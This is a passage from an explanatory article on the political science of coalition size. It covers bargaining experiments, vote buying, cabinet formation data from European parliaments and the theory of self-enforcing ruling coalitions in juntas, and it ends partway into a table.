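Without messages, the observed shares are closer to an equal split within a bare majority than to the model's prediction. This is only rough evidence for an equal split, because the averages include proposals that paid everyone, and proposers who excluded someone presumably kept more. The figure for seven players comes from a single study with 28 participants. But the pattern in groups of three is hard to reconcile with the model. Cutting d from 1 to 0.5 makes waiting much less attractive, which should let proposers offer their partners half as much, yet proposers did not keep any more. Baranski and Morton also rearranged the formula so that two coefficients, one for d and one for group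 size, would each equal 1 if proposers followed it. The estimate for d was −0.11, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the estimate for group size was 0.14.

Players also remembered how others had treated them, contrary to the assumption of stationary strategies. After a failed proposal in a group of three, the other two players offered the failed proposer 17% of the money on average, 15 percentage points less than they offered each other. In groups of five, players who had voted no offered 11% to the failed proposer and 17% to others. A greedy proposer therefore risks lower offers later as well as delay. But retaliation explains only part of the shortfall. Baranski and Morton calculated that in groups of three the other players could expect 36% of the money after a rejection. A proposer who paid a partner that much could still have kept 64%, but proposers who could not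 exchange messages kept between 49% and 56% on average.

Proposers did better when players could send messages. Marina Agranov and Chloe Tergiman let members of five-person committees write to any other member before the proposal. Agranov (2020), in *Legislative Bargaining Experiments*, compares the bargaining that followed to an auction for places in the majority. Members named the lowest share they would accept, and the proposer chose those who asked for the least. Baranski and Morton estimate that messages made a bare-majority proposal about 33 percentage points more likely in groups of three and 18 points more likely in groups of five.

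In Butterworth's five-player game, a member who feared exclusion paid to stay and so enlarged the winning coalition. Bidding has the opposite effect here because shares cannot be negative. A surplus member can offer at most to accept nothing, which leaves the proposer no better off, so bidding only lowers the price of the votes the proposer needs. Members of committees that needed unanimity had no such competition to exploit. They wrote mostly to the whole group, often about fairness, and divided the money more equally.

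Most of this evidence comes from the United States and the United Kingdom. In *Exclusionary bargaining behavior in 14 countries*, Baranski and Haas (2025) ran the three-person game with 1,485 university students on six continents. Each student played 15 games with anonymous partners who changed every time, so nobody could build a reputation. The share of proposals that left exactly one member with nothing ranged from 19% in Austria to 72% in China, with a median of 42%. Baranski and Haas counted members as excluded only if they were offered nothing, which lowers their figures compared with the pooled analysis but cannot explain the differences between countries.

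Women proposed exclusion less often than men, by 10 to 15 percentage points depending on the controls used, and left-leaning students proposed it less often than right-leaning ones. Students who did well on three reasoning puzzles proposed it 11 to 17 points more often. This last difference faded by the final three games, which suggests that some players had included everyone because they had not yet noticed that they could exclude someone. The differences by gender and politics persisted, so they probably reflect preferences. Exclusion was also more common in countries where people are more accepting of hierarchy, but a comparison of 14 countries cannot establish that this is the cause.

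Some experiments gave the players unequal resources or votes. *Strength Is Still a Weakness in Coalition Formation* reports a three-player game in which the strongest player belonged to 15% of the coalitions formed, compared with 72.5% and 92.5% for the other two. Strong players initially claimed larger shares, and most first offers went to weaker players. The strongest player's frequent exclusion matches the proportional rule's result for the players with powers of 3, 4 and 5.

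The result was different in an experiment where one player's extra votes made a majority easier to assemble. Guillaume Fréchette, John Kagel and Massimo Morelli gave one of five players three votes and the other four one vote each. The strong player needs only one partner to win, while the weak players can win without the strong player only if all four combine. Baron and Ferejohn's model predicts that weak players will choose the strong one as a partner about 25% of the time, but Baranski and Morton report that they did so about 70% of the time. Weak players kept 46.9% of the money in a pair with the strong player and 31.9% in a coalition of weak players. They seem to have preferred the majority with fewer people to pay, which is close to Riker's reasoning, although he measured a coalition's size by its members' weight rather than their number.

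In all these games, unlike in real legislatures, a lottery decides who may propose. Agranov and Tergiman ran other experiments in which players bargained repeatedly. The standard prediction explained some of the results when the right to propose was random, but it failed when that right depended on what the players did. Legislators choose their leaders and deal with the same colleagues for years, so their position is closer to the second case.

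### Making a majority too expensive to break

In the model so far, nobody outside the legislature tries to change the outcome. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) considers two vote buyers on opposite sides of a bill. One makes offers first, and the other then gets a last chance to break up the first buyer's majority with offers of its own. The paper shows that the first buyer may spend less by paying for more votes than the bill needs.

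Suppose a chamber has three members who don't care about the bill and vote for whichever side pays them more. One buyer pays first, and then a rival can spend up to V to defeat it. If the first buyer pays only two members, the third will vote with the rival for next to nothing, so the rival needs to win over just one of the two. The first buyer must therefore pay each of them V, for a total of 2V. If the first buyer pays all three members, the rival has to win over two. Any two payments must then add up to V, so V/2 each is enough, for a total of 1.5V.

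The saving grows with the size of the chamber. In a chamber of 101, the rival needs 51 votes and can win over the unpaid members for almost nothing.

| Members paid | Members the rival must win back | Payment to each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 1 | V | 51V |
| 52 | 2 | V/2 | 26V |
| 60 | 10 | V/10 | 6V |
| 75 | 25 | V/25 | 3V |
| 101 | 51 | V/51 | about 2V |

Adding one member to a bare majority nearly halves its cost, because the rival then has to win back two members instead of one. Each further member saves less, and expanding from 75 members to all 101 saves only about V.

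The buyer would not pay everyone if some members opposed the bill. Suppose that 60 of the 101 are indifferent and each of the other 41 would need half of V to become indifferent. Adding one of them to a coalition of 60 would cut the payments needed to hold off the rival from 6V to about 5.55V, a saving of 0.45V, but would cost 0.5V in compensation. The buyer does best to stop at 60, nine more than a majority. Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, worked out how the best size depends on such preferences and when it is a bare majority or the whole chamber. He also found errors in the original paper. In *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions* (2000), Groseclose and Snyder accepted his counterexample to one of their propositions. They restored the proposition by assuming that the winning buyer does not bribe every member of the coalition, and they still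 expected bare majorities to be rare when two sides buy votes.

Unlike Riker's information effect, Groseclose and Snyder's argument requires no uncertainty. The buyer knows exactly how every member will vote and how much the rival will spend. The argument does depend on the rival moving last, because a buyer who could make the final offer would need only enough votes to win.

Members who are surplus on the day of the vote can thus be worth paying while a rival can still bid, but they are of no use to the buyer once the rival has given up or run out of money. In a single vote this makes no difference, because members already have their payments. If a coalition paid its members year after year, the buyer would have reason to stop paying some of them once the threat had passed. This extends the model, which ends with the vote, but it is consistent with Riker's expectation that coalitions shrink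 after victory.

### Projects for every district

The political scientist Barry Weingast proposed a different explanation in *A Rational Choice Perspective on Congressional Norms* (1979). Spending bills in the US Congress often had something for nearly every district and passed by large margins, even though a bare majority could have kept the projects for itself. Political scientists call this practice *universalism*. Weingast argued that legislators who don't know whether they will be in the next majority are better off if everyone gets a project.

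Suppose each of three members wants a project that costs 3 and is worth 6 to their district, and all districts share the taxes equally. Under universalism, the legislature builds all three projects, and each district pays 3 and gains 6, for a net gain of 3. If two members form a majority and build only their own projects, the total cost is 6 and each district pays 2. The two winners gain 4 each and the third district loses 2. A member who is equally likely to be any of the three has an expected gain of 2, so universalism is better for each member before the majority forms. With n members, the expected gain from a bare majority is (n + 1)/(2n) of the gain from universalism, a fraction that approaches one half as the chamber grows.

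Universalism does better here because a bare majority leaves worthwhile projects unbuilt. If the members were dividing a fixed sum of money, each could expect 1/n of it either way, and only members who disliked risk would prefer to include everyone. The argument also fails for projects that cost more than they are worth. If each project were worth only 2.5, universalism would leave every district 0.5 worse off. A bare majority would waste less, with an expected loss of a third of a unit per member, although the two winners would still gain 0.5 each at the loser's expense. Large majorities for local spending may therefore mean either that legislators are sharing the gains widely or that they are wasting money in every district.

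Members have reason to adopt universalism before they know who will be in the majority, but once two of them know they are in it, each can gain 4 instead of 3 by dropping the third. Weingast's argument gives a reason why legislators would want to protect surplus partners, but it also needs something that makes them keep to universalism, such as committee procedures or an established norm.

### What recorded votes reveal

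Roll calls, which record how each member voted, seem to offer an obvious test of these ideas, and Hardin had cited lopsided ones in the US House of Representatives as evidence against the size principle. Riker and Niemi had studied House roll calls in *The Stability of Coalitions on Roll Calls in the House of Representatives* (1962), but they examined how stable coalitions were from one vote to the next rather than how large they were, since a stable coalition can be of any size.

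It is difficult to exclude trivial votes fairly. Riker's 1959 measure of a roll call's significance, for example, is highest when every member votes and the margin is as narrow as possible. Votes chosen in that way will be close by construction, so they cannot be used to test whether important votes tend to be close.

Laakso's *Rikerin voittavan koalition suuruuden periaate ja sen soveltaminen Suomen eduskunnan äänestyskäyttäytymiseen* examines 450 votes in the Finnish parliament between 1964 and 1966, with 150 under each of three governments, one made up of civil servants, one of centre-right parties and one led by the left. For each vote, Laakso compared the winners' actual surplus with the surplus they would have had if every member had been present and had followed their party's majority. The actual surplus was usually smaller, and most of the exceptions were in combinations of parties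 that occurred only a few times. Laakso took this as support for Riker.

The evidence is weaker than he thought, because absences alone would produce the same pattern. Under the first two governments, the most common division was five non-socialist parties against three parties of the left. If all 200 members had voted on party lines, the winners would have had 113 votes against 87, a surplus of 12. If a fifth of the members on each side are absent, the result is about 90 to 70, and the surplus falls to 9 without anyone trying to shrink the majority. The actual averages were 10.7 and 11.0. The Social Democrats joined the non-socialist parties in 54 of the 300 votes under these governments, and the average surplus in those votes was more than 35. A party leader trying to win by the smallest possible margin would hardly have let that happen so often.

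Laakso's figures also show that the majority on a particular vote often differed from the governing coalition. The winning side consisted of exactly the governing parties in 13.3% of votes under the centre-right government and 40% under the left-led one.

Party discipline is one reason roll calls in general are a poor test of Riker's argument. The argument concerns leaders who choose how many partners to recruit, but when parties vote as blocs, elections determine the size of the majority. A disciplined party with 240 of the 435 seats in the US House wins with 22 more votes than it needs, though nobody recruited them.

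Recorded votes also hide the bargains that matter most to the theory. A leader may have promises from several members who would rather vote no and will support the bill only if their votes are needed. If the bill passes without them, the record shows them as opponents. Other members may add to the majority without taking any of the spoils, because the outcome is already clear and there is no advantage in being on the losing side. Laboratory researchers can see who gets paid, which roll calls don't record.

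Many votes are lopsided because the matter is routine and hardly anyone objects. Including them makes large majorities look more common than they are in contested votes. The required number of votes can also differ from a simple majority. Most bills in the US Senate need 60 of 100 votes to end debate, so a bill that passes with 60 may have had no votes to spare.

Aref and Neal (2020), in *Detecting coalitions by optimally partitioning signed networks of political collaboration*, studied Congress using bill co-sponsorship records from 1979 to 2016 instead of roll calls. They treated two legislators as allies if they co-sponsored significantly more bills together than chance would produce, and as opponents if they co-sponsored significantly fewer. They then divided each chamber into two groups to minimize the number of allied pairs split between groups and opposing pairs placed together. In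 both chambers, the larger group came increasingly from a single party.

Aref and Neal also found that the size of a party's majority did not explain how many bills became law. In the House, though not in the Senate, more bills became law when the larger group was more uniformly of one party. This fits Riker's view that a leader does better by satisfying one interest than by trying to hold many together. But co-sponsorship does not record who gained from the bills, and the size principle is about how many members a coalition has, not its party make-up. Party cabinets allow a more direct test, because anyone can see which parties hold ministries and whether the government needs their seats.

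## How often cabinets carry surplus parties, and what becomes of them

In a parliamentary democracy, a cabinet can govern only as long as parliament does not vote it out. When no party has a majority of the seats, several parties often govern together and divide the ministries. Some of these cabinets are minimal winning and others are oversized. A third type, the minority cabinet, has no majority and needs votes, or at least abstentions, from parties outside it. If parties wanted only ministries and knew one another's strength, the size principle would predict that all cabinets are minimal winning.

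### Counting cabinets

Michael Laver and Norman Schofield (1990) counted 196 cabinets that took office in 12 European democracies between 1945 and 1987, at times when no party had a majority. Paul Mitchell and Benjamin Nyblade (2008) covered 17 European democracies up to 1999. *Preliminary Insights into the Formation of Minimal Winning Coalitions in Western Europe* (Improta 2023) extended the record to 698 cabinets in 20 countries up to 2021. The table leaves out single-party majority cabinets, since they had no partners to drop.

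| Count | Period | Cabinets | Minimal winning | Oversized | Minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laver and Schofield | 1945–1987 | 196 | 39% | 23% | 37% |
| Mitchell and Nyblade | 1945–1999 | 353 | 35% | 25% | 40% |
| Improta | 1945–2021 | about 580 | 34% | 37% | 29% |

Minimal winning cabinets make up between a third and two fifths of each count. The larger share of oversized cabinets in the last row may partly reflect a different definition. Improta describes a minimal winning coalition as one with the smallest number of parties that can secure a majority. Taken literally, this would make a three-party cabinet oversized whenever some two parties could have formed a majority, even if the three-party cabinet needed all its members. His figures also include 26 Swiss cabinets, none of them minimal winning.

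These counts treat every cabinet as one case, however long it lasted, so countries whose cabinets fall often count for more. France, Italy and Finland supply 205 of Improta's 698 cabinets. Weighting cabinets by their time in office leads to much the same conclusion. Across 31 parliamentary democracies in and outside Europe from 1945 to 2010, the weighted shares are 39% minimal winning, 33% oversized and the rest minority.

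Countries vary widely around these averages. Almost 80% of Austrian and German cabinets were minimal winning, compared with about 60% in Iceland and hardly any in Denmark or Finland. Some cabinets also fall between the types, such as Italy's four-party cabinet of 1992–93, which held 331 of 630 seats and would have had exactly half without its smallest party.

A third may still be more than chance would produce. Suppose a 100-seat parliament has four parties: the Left with 25 seats, the Centre-left with 30, the Centre with 10 and the Right with 35. They could form 15 cabinets, three of them minimal winning, five oversized and seven minority. Choosing at random would therefore produce a minimal winning cabinet 20% of the time. Real parties seem to form them more often, although the comparison depends on the number of parties and their sizes.

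Early statistical tests gave similar results. Laver (1998), in *Models of Government Formation*, reviews three independent studies from 1973 that compared three predictions: any minimal winning coalition, the one with the fewest seats (Riker's version), and the one with the fewest parties. The first and broadest prediction did best. Parties apparently care more about whether they need a partner than about how many seats it brings.

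### Governing without a majority

Minority cabinets are as hard for the size principle to explain as oversized ones. If a cabinet's parties hold 40 of 100 seats, the parties holding the other 60 could vote it out and take every ministry. When they leave it in office, they give up spoils, just as the members of an oversized cabinet do when they share ministries with a party they don't need. Riker's reasoning explains neither choice, because in his games a group that can win does so.

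As Laver recounts, the political scientist Kaare Strøm argued that minority cabinets form because parties in government must make compromises that lose them votes at the next election, so some parties may prefer to stay out. Parties also give up less by staying out in places such as Scandinavia, where parliamentary committees give the opposition a say in legislation.

The largest party's size and position also matter. In Crombez's (1994) model, the cabinet changes from oversized to minimal winning to minority as the largest party grows and moves toward the political centre. He found support for the model in 11 parliamentary democracies. The pattern makes sense if opponents on either side of a large centre party disagree with each other more than with the party in power, because they may then be unable to use a majority they hold between them.

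Other minority cabinets effectively have a majority because a *support party* promises to vote with them on questions that decide their survival, in return for policy concessions rather than ministries. According to The Loop's *It's time we rescued minority governments from their reputation for instability*, more than half of all minority cabinets in the 2010s rested on a public, written agreement of this kind.

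Whether the size principle holds can depend on whether support parties are counted as coalition members. Damgaard (1969), in *The Parliamentary Basis of Danish Governments*, counted them for Denmark between 1906 and 1968, excluding the all-party governments of the 1940s. He found that no winning coalition included a surplus party, which fits the version of the principle that counts parties rather than seats. Only four election periods produced an exact bare majority of seats, and the other coalitions had between one and nine seats more than they needed. Damgaard thought the exact version of Riker's principle had little relevance to Denmark because parties voted as blocs, so a coalition could not recruit only part of one.

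This is some of the strongest evidence for minimal winning coalitions in any country, but it is partly a product of Damgaard's choices. He left out small parties, such as the Communists, that the main parties would not accept as partners. He also found several periods in which a minority cabinet had no regular support at all, which the size principle does not explain. The result also depends on counting a policy concession to a support party as a share of the spoils. That is reasonable, but it makes the spoils harder to measure, and a policy concession to one party, unlike a ministry, does not necessarily leave less for the others.

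### What a surplus party costs its partners

Parties tend to receive ministries in proportion to the seats they bring to a coalition. This regularity, known as Gamson's law, can be used to estimate what the remaining partners would gain from an expulsion. Eric Browne and Mark Franklin tested it in 1973 and found that seat shares accounted for 93% of the variation in ministry shares. Laver calls this one of the strongest relationships in political science.

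Coalition parties receive ministries roughly in proportion to the seats they contribute, though small parties tend to get slightly more than their share and large ones slightly less. Rasch, Forum and Bucur (2023), in *Portfolio Allocation in Parliamentary Governments*, examined 569 coalition governments in 30 democracies between 1945 and 2014. In Belgium before the constitutional reform of 1993, the prime minister's party brought 47% of the coalition's seats on average and received 40% of the posts, so its partners received about a third more ministries per seat than it did.

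Part of this advantage may depend on which ministries small parties get. Bucur (2016, *In coalitions, parties tend to receive their proportional share of ministries*) found that small and large parties both receive roughly their fair share after weighting posts by importance. But Rasch and colleagues report that this weighting made only a marginal difference in earlier studies.

Cabinets divide posts very differently from the majorities in Baron and Ferejohn's model, where the proposer keeps more than half the prize. Rasch and colleagues attribute the difference to what happens after the cabinet forms. In the model, partners vote once, while in a parliament they can bring the government down at any time, so a prime minister has reason to keep them content. When the rules make a government hard to remove, the prime minister's party gets more posts relative to its seats. Israel elected its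 prime minister directly between 1996 and 2003 and required an absolute majority to remove the government. During that period, the prime minister's party brought 39% of the coalition's seats on average and received 52% of the posts. Before 1996, it had brought 69% and received 66%. Another explanation, from the political scientists Carroll and Cox in *The Logic of Gamson's Law*, is that parties agree on proportional shares before an election so that each has a stake in campaigning for the alliance.

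A surplus party cannot bring the government down by itself, so it should get very little in return for its votes. Under McKelvey and Smith's theorem, a coalition can include surplus partners only if they receive no share. If a surplus party gets ministries in proportion to its seats, its partners are giving up ministries for votes they don't need and would gain by expelling it.

The remaining parties would gain little by expelling a surplus partner. If spoils are shared in proportion to seats, a coalition with S seats that drops a partner with w seats multiplies every remaining party's share by S/(S − w). The remaining parties must still have a majority, so this factor can be no larger than S divided by the seats needed for one. A coalition with 60 of 100 seats needs 51, so expelling a surplus party can raise the others' shares by at most 18%. A prime minister's party with 10 posts in a cabinet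 of 20 would gain fewer than two. Expulsion was far more tempting in the earlier example with powers of 3, 4 and 5, because the coalition included everyone and the strongest partner held 42% of the spoils. Most cabinets leave a large opposition outside, and they probably need any party whose expulsion would free many ministries.

### Why parties accept partners they do not need

With so little to gain, even a modest benefit from an extra partner can justify giving it ministries. One possible benefit is protection against unreliable supporters, as in Riker's information effect, where leaders recruit extra members because they are unsure of some of the ones they have. This effect should matter most where deputies often vote against their own party. That fits Damgaard's finding that Danish parties, which were highly disciplined, formed no coalitions with surplus parties in ordinary times.

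Clifford Carrubba and Craig Volden proposed a different benefit, that a surplus partner helps the others keep their promises. Suppose five equal parties decide by majority, and each wants a law that would give it 6 points and take 1 point from every party, including itself. If three parties agree to pass one another's laws, each gains 3 points overall. But once the first party has its law, it does better to vote against the other two laws. Both then fail, so the first party gains 5 points and its partners each lose 1.

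If four parties make the agreement, each gains only 2. No single party can then defeat the remaining laws, because the other three have enough votes to pass them, so no party gains by breaking the agreement alone. Two parties acting together could still break it. These parties are guarding against one another, not against a rival's offers as the vote buyer does in Groseclose and Snyder's model.

Volden and Carrubba (2004), in *The Formation of Oversized Coalitions in Parliamentary Democracies*, tested five theories of coalition formation against one another with data from 24 countries and found support for this one. They tested which cabinets form, so their results don't show how long the parties keep the extra partner. In the example, the surplus partner is useful only until all the promised laws have passed. If the parties planned no further deals, they would then have less reason to keep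 it.

Some surplus parties are necessary because the cabinet needs more than a simple majority. Belgium requires two thirds of the votes to amend its constitution, and its cabinets were often oversized during the long reform that made it a federal state in 1993. Finland required two thirds or five sixths for certain economic laws until the early 1990s. Researchers who set the quota at half the seats will classify such cabinets as oversized, even if they have no votes to spare for their main task.

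A second chamber that can block laws could have the same effect, but the evidence is mixed. *Institutional veto players and cabinet formation* (2016) reports that, in 21 democracies between 1955 and 2012, potential cabinets were more likely to form if they controlled such chambers or could overcome minority vetoes. According to Ganghof and Eppner (2016), these institutions seem to have shaped cabinets in Finland, Japan and Sweden, but upper houses had no visible effect in Australia and Germany. Damgaard observed that most of Denmark's winning coalitions lacked a majority in the upper house before the country abolished it in 1953. In *Government Formation and Political Institutions*, Hellström (2024) judges that research has reached few definitive conclusions about how political institutions influence which governments form.

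Parties may also accept a surplus partner because of its place on the political spectrum. Robert Axelrod predicted in 1970 that cabinets would be *connected*, meaning that their parties sit next to one another from left to right, and that every party would be needed for either the majority or the connection. In the four-party parliament, the Centre-left and the Right together have a majority of 65 seats, but the Centre lies between them. Axelrod's theory therefore allows a cabinet of all three, although the other two do not need the Centre's votes. Abram de Swaan, another early coalition theorist, used the parties' actual positions and predicted the connected coalition with the smallest distance between its outermost members.

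Adjacency explains why a middle party is easy to include, since it asks for no policy outside the range its partners already span. It is less clear why those partners should give it ministries, because dropping it would leave them just as far apart. Tests of the idea can also be circular. Scholars often placed Germany's Free Democrats in the centre partly because they governed with the Social Democrats from 1969 to 1982, and then used that position to explain the coalition. Damgaard found that Danish coalitions always fit a fixed order of parties, but he had worked out the order from the coalitions.

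Parties also sometimes govern together because they face a common threat. Ian Budge and Valentine Herman examined 21 countries between 1945 and 1978 and found that, when the democratic system was in immediate danger, 72% of new cabinets included all the significant parties that supported it. Improta found that oversized cabinets outnumbered minimal winning ones by a wider margin in periods of economic trouble. Neither finding supports the size principle when cabinets form, but both raise the question of what the parties do once the threat has passed.

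### How oversized cabinets end

Cabinet counts describe coalitions only at the time they form. It is harder to establish whether the members later expel a surplus party, because researchers have mostly studied how long cabinets last rather than which parties left and why.

Lawrence Dodd predicted in the 1970s that minimal winning cabinets would be durable, while oversized and minority cabinets would be short-lived. The averages partly support his prediction, since majority cabinets tend to last longer than minority ones. But as Laver points out, much of the variation comes from differences between countries. Denmark, Finland and Italy have had many minority or oversized cabinets and frequent changes of government, while majority coalitions have been the norm in Austria, Germany and Luxembourg, where cabinets last longer. Italian cabinets have lasted almost a year on average and German ones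 about three. The surplus parties may have made Italian cabinets fragile, or the divisions that made those cabinets fragile may also have led them to take in more parties.

Later studies, which Laver also reviews, treat cabinets as exposed to shocks such as scandals and economic crises, and estimate which features help them survive. They found that cabinets last longer if their members are ideologically close. On that evidence, a surplus party that widens the cabinet's range of views should shorten its life more than one that sits between the other members. Neither kind of study shows whether it was the surplus party that left or was expelled.

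ParlGov's *Snippet · cabinet types* (2018) announced a script that sorts all cabinets in the ParlGov database into minority, minimal winning and surplus. A researcher could use it to find surplus cabinets that became minimal winning ones without an election in between. The classification would not distinguish an expulsion from a resignation, however, because the cabinet loses the same party either way.

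In Switzerland, the largest parties have shared the government for decades under the "magic formula", and surplus partners have stayed. Denmark comes closer to Riker's expectation. The all-party government that took office after the liberation in May 1945 disagreed on almost every major issue, and ministers described it as a debating society. It broke up within half a year. A Liberal minority cabinet replaced it with support from the Conservatives and the Radicals, and the three parties together had the smallest possible majority. Damgaard took this as support for the size principle. But the occupation that had brought the parties together had just ended, and his account describes the whole coalition dissolving rather than some members removing others.

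An earlier Danish case did involve expulsion. The Reform-Liberal Party held about two thirds of the seats in the lower house after 1901. Around 1904–05, under J. C. Christensen, it expelled a group of members who later became the Radicals, and the rest formed the smallest possible majority with Christensen as prime minister. Damgaard says the leaders consciously reduced their coalition, but he gives no historical evidence for their motives. The Liberals and Radicals were later unable to cooperate, chiefly because of defence policy, so a policy dispute could also explain the split. Even if Damgaard is right, expelling members of one's own party differs from dropping a cabinet partner with its own voters and organization.

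The Greek coalition of 2012 is a clearer case of a surplus party in a cabinet. After the election in May, ND and PASOK had 108 and 41 of the 300 seats, two short of a majority. DIMAR, with 19 seats, could have supplied the votes but refused, and Greece held another election in June. This time ND won 129 seats and PASOK 33, which gave them 11 more than they needed for a majority. DIMAR won 17 and joined them, although its votes were now surplus. Koki and Leonardos attribute the agreement to pressure at home and abroad for a stable government.

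| Party | Seats | Share of the coalition's seats | Ministers, August 2012 | Share of ministers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ND | 129 | 72% | 13 | 76% |
| PASOK | 33 | 18% | 2 | 12% |
| DIMAR | 17 | 9% | 2 | 12% |

DIMAR had half as many seats as PASOK and nominated as many ministers, but its partners had little to gain from expelling it. Their proportional shares would have risen by about 10%, which in a cabinet of 17 is worth 1.3 posts to ND and a third of a post to PASOK. They could have lost much more, because the coalition had 179 seats with DIMAR, one short of the 180 votes needed to elect a president, and only 162 without it. When the vote came in December 2014, the government's candidate received 168 votes, and part of DIMAR's group opposed him. Deputies had changed sides by then, so the seats from 2012 don't translate exactly into votes, but ND and PASOK had a strong reason to stay on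 good terms with DIMAR.

Koki and Leonardos write that DIMAR withdrew in June 2013, after constant friction within the coalition. They do not suggest that the other parties expelled it, and given the seat numbers, expelling it would probably have been unwise. Being surplus may still have contributed to DIMAR's departure. Because the cabinet did not need its votes day to day, DIMAR could not threaten to bring it down if its partners ignored its views. Its partners could therefore disagree with it at less risk, much as Riker's leader satisfies one interest and lets the others leave if they are offended. If so, DIMAR's surplus status helped cause its departure, but ND and PASOK were not trying to take a larger share of the spoils.

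## Why fear of being next can hold a coalition together

When DIMAR left the Greek cabinet, it kept its seats in parliament and could vote against its former partners. An expelled junta member usually loses their troops and office, and sometimes their life. The remaining members then hold all the effective power, and some of them may have enough to expel someone else. In *Autocracy* (1987), the American economist Gordon Tullock conjectured that juntas tend to shrink until one man rules.

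Tullock thought that rulers had most to fear from the people around them. As Apolte (2015) explains in *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution*, an ordinary citizen who joins a revolt takes a large personal risk for a benefit that everyone will share, so most citizens stay at home. But high officials can hope to gain a better position, and they have the means to threaten the ruler. Tullock wrote that "in a real sense a dictator lives in a state of nature". Members of a junta are in much the same position toward one another, since no court or police force above them can enforce an agreement.

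Riker's argument also leads to a single ruler if the winners keep applying it. Suppose players with powers of 3, 4 and 5 have won together, and players 3 and 4 expel player 5. Player 4 then holds more than half of the remaining power of 7, so it expels player 3 as well. Player 3 can foresee this, and it does better to reject player 4's proposal to expel player 5 and keep a quarter of the spoils. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin based a theory of ruling groups on that refusal.

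### When a coalition is safe from its own members

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin set out this theory in *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006) and published it as a journal article in 2008. Each member of a coalition has a fixed amount of power. A group of members can expel all the others if its power exceeds a share q of the coalition's total, where q is at least one half. Promises are not binding, so two members who agree to stop after one expulsion may break the agreement when it suits them. Expelled members cannot return, and their power no longer counts. When the expulsions stop, the survivors divide the spoils in proportion to their power. Members look ahead and care only about this final division.

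Under these rules, a member deciding whether to help expel someone needs to know whether the smaller group would last. Acemoglu and colleagues start with the smallest groups. A single ruler is *self-enforcing*, because nobody is left to expel him. A larger coalition is self-enforcing if no group inside it both has the power to expel the rest and is self-enforcing itself. Whether a coalition of three will last therefore depends on the single members and pairs within it. The results for groups of up to three then determine which groups of four will last, and so on.

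The *ruling coalition* is the group that remains at the end. If the whole coalition is self-enforcing, everyone stays. Otherwise, the weakest self-enforcing group with enough power to expel the rest does so. Its members prefer it to any other self-enforcing group they could belong to, because each gets a larger share when the group's total power is smaller, and nobody outside the group has the power to stop them. As long as no two groups have exactly the same power, this procedure gives a single answer. Acemoglu and colleagues derived it from general requirements and showed that players in a game with explicit proposals and votes would arrive at the same group.

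The procedure keeps Riker's idea that winners want a small coalition, but it limits the choice to groups that can last. Players who look ahead reach the final group in one step, because anyone who would be expelled in a second round refuses to join the first. The theory therefore does not predict a long series of purges unless something unexpected happens between them.

### Which members lose their place

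Suppose q is one half, so that a group needs more than half of the coalition's power to expel the rest. A pair of unequal players is never self-enforcing, because the stronger player has more than half of the pair's power and can rule alone. This makes players 3, 4 and 5, numbered by their power, safe together. Any two of them could expel the third, so each is a surplus partner, but the weaker member of the remaining pair would then lose everything to the stronger one. Player 4 would gladly attack player 5 with player 3's help, and player 5 would gladly attack with either of the others, but the weaker partner refuses in each case. Acemoglu and colleagues infer that juntas of three should be more common than juntas of two.

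A fourth player with a power of 10 raises the total to 22, so expelling anyone now takes more than 11. Player 10 needs a partner, but none of the others will help it, because after expelling even one of them it would hold more than half of the remaining power and could then expel the rest alone. Players 3, 4 and 5 have 12 between them and are safe with one another. They expel player 10, the strongest member, and their shares of the spoils rise from 14%, 18% and 23% to 25%, 33% and 42%.

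With powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the weakest member goes instead. The total is 23, so a group needs more than 11.5. The minimum winning coalition is players 2 and 10, with 12, but player 2 would be foolish to join it because player 10 would expel it at once. Players 2, 4 and 7 also have enough power, but player 7 has more than half of their 13 and could expel the other two. The only self-enforcing group with enough power is 4, 7 and 10. Player 10 has just under half of their 21, and any two members who expelled the third would then break up themselves. These three expel player 2, which makes each of their shares about a tenth larger. The expulsion would not be worthwhile if it destroyed more than 9% of the spoils.

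A coalition whose members have powers of 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20 keeps all of them. The total is 42, so a group needs more than 21 to expel the others. Players 3, 4, 5 and 10 have 22 together and could expel player 20, but player 10 won't join because the other three would then expel it, as in the four-player example. Without player 10, they have only 12. Player 20 needs at least one partner to expel anyone, and nobody will help because player 20 could then expel its partners too. Even if only player 3 were expelled, the remaining three would have 19 against player 20's 20.

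Each of the four weaker players thus depends on all the others. If an accident kills player 3, the weakest, player 20 gains a majority and rules alone. If player 20, the strongest, dies, players 3, 4 and 5 expel player 10 and share power. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, compare this second outcome to the succession after Stalin.

Unequal coalitions can also be self-enforcing at other sizes. Polborn and Polborn (2025), in *Power Consolidation*, give the example of four players with powers of 20, 11, 7 and 3. If the player with 20 helped to remove anyone, it would then have a majority by itself. If the others removed that player, the player with 11 would have a majority of the remaining 21.

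### Why nearly equal partners end in groups of 1, 3, 7 or 15

When members have almost the same power, whether a group is safe depends only on its size. A pair is unsafe because one member is always slightly stronger and can expel the other. Three members are safe because expelling one would take a pair, and the weaker member of that pair would be expelled next. In a group of four or five, any three members have a majority and are safe with one another, so they expel the rest. Six members are also unsafe, because small differences in power give some trio slightly more than half of the total.

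A group of seven is safe because expelling anyone would take at least four members, and groups of four, five and six are all unsafe. The next safe size is always one more than twice the previous one, because that is the smallest group in which a safe group of the previous size falls short of a majority. The safe sizes are 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on, each one less than a power of two. A nearly equal group of any other size shrinks to the largest safe size below it, so a group of fourteen would expel seven members.

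This pattern is hard to take literally for larger groups. The safety of fifteen members depends on all of them working out what fourteen would do, then thirteen, and so on, and trusting the others to have reached the same answer. The general point is more plausible than the exact numbers. A member has reason to protect a surplus partner if, without that partner, the member itself could be outvoted.

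Egorov and Sonin think the theory fits evidence from modern autocracies. They cite Francois, Rainer and Trebbi, who found that ruling coalitions in African countries are relatively large and include ethnic groups roughly in proportion to their size. This counts against the idea that one faction usually takes everything. It is weaker evidence for the theory, which predicts large coalitions for some distributions of power and one-man rule for others. Rulers who fear a popular revolt also have reason to include many groups, whether or not those groups fear being expelled next.

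### How safeguards can make a member more vulnerable

Members of a junta might try to protect themselves by requiring more than a simple majority to expel someone. For players 3, 4 and 5, this works only if the requirement is very strict. The table applies the same procedure to these players with different values of q.

| Share of power needed (q) | Pairs that could expel the third player and last | Outcome |
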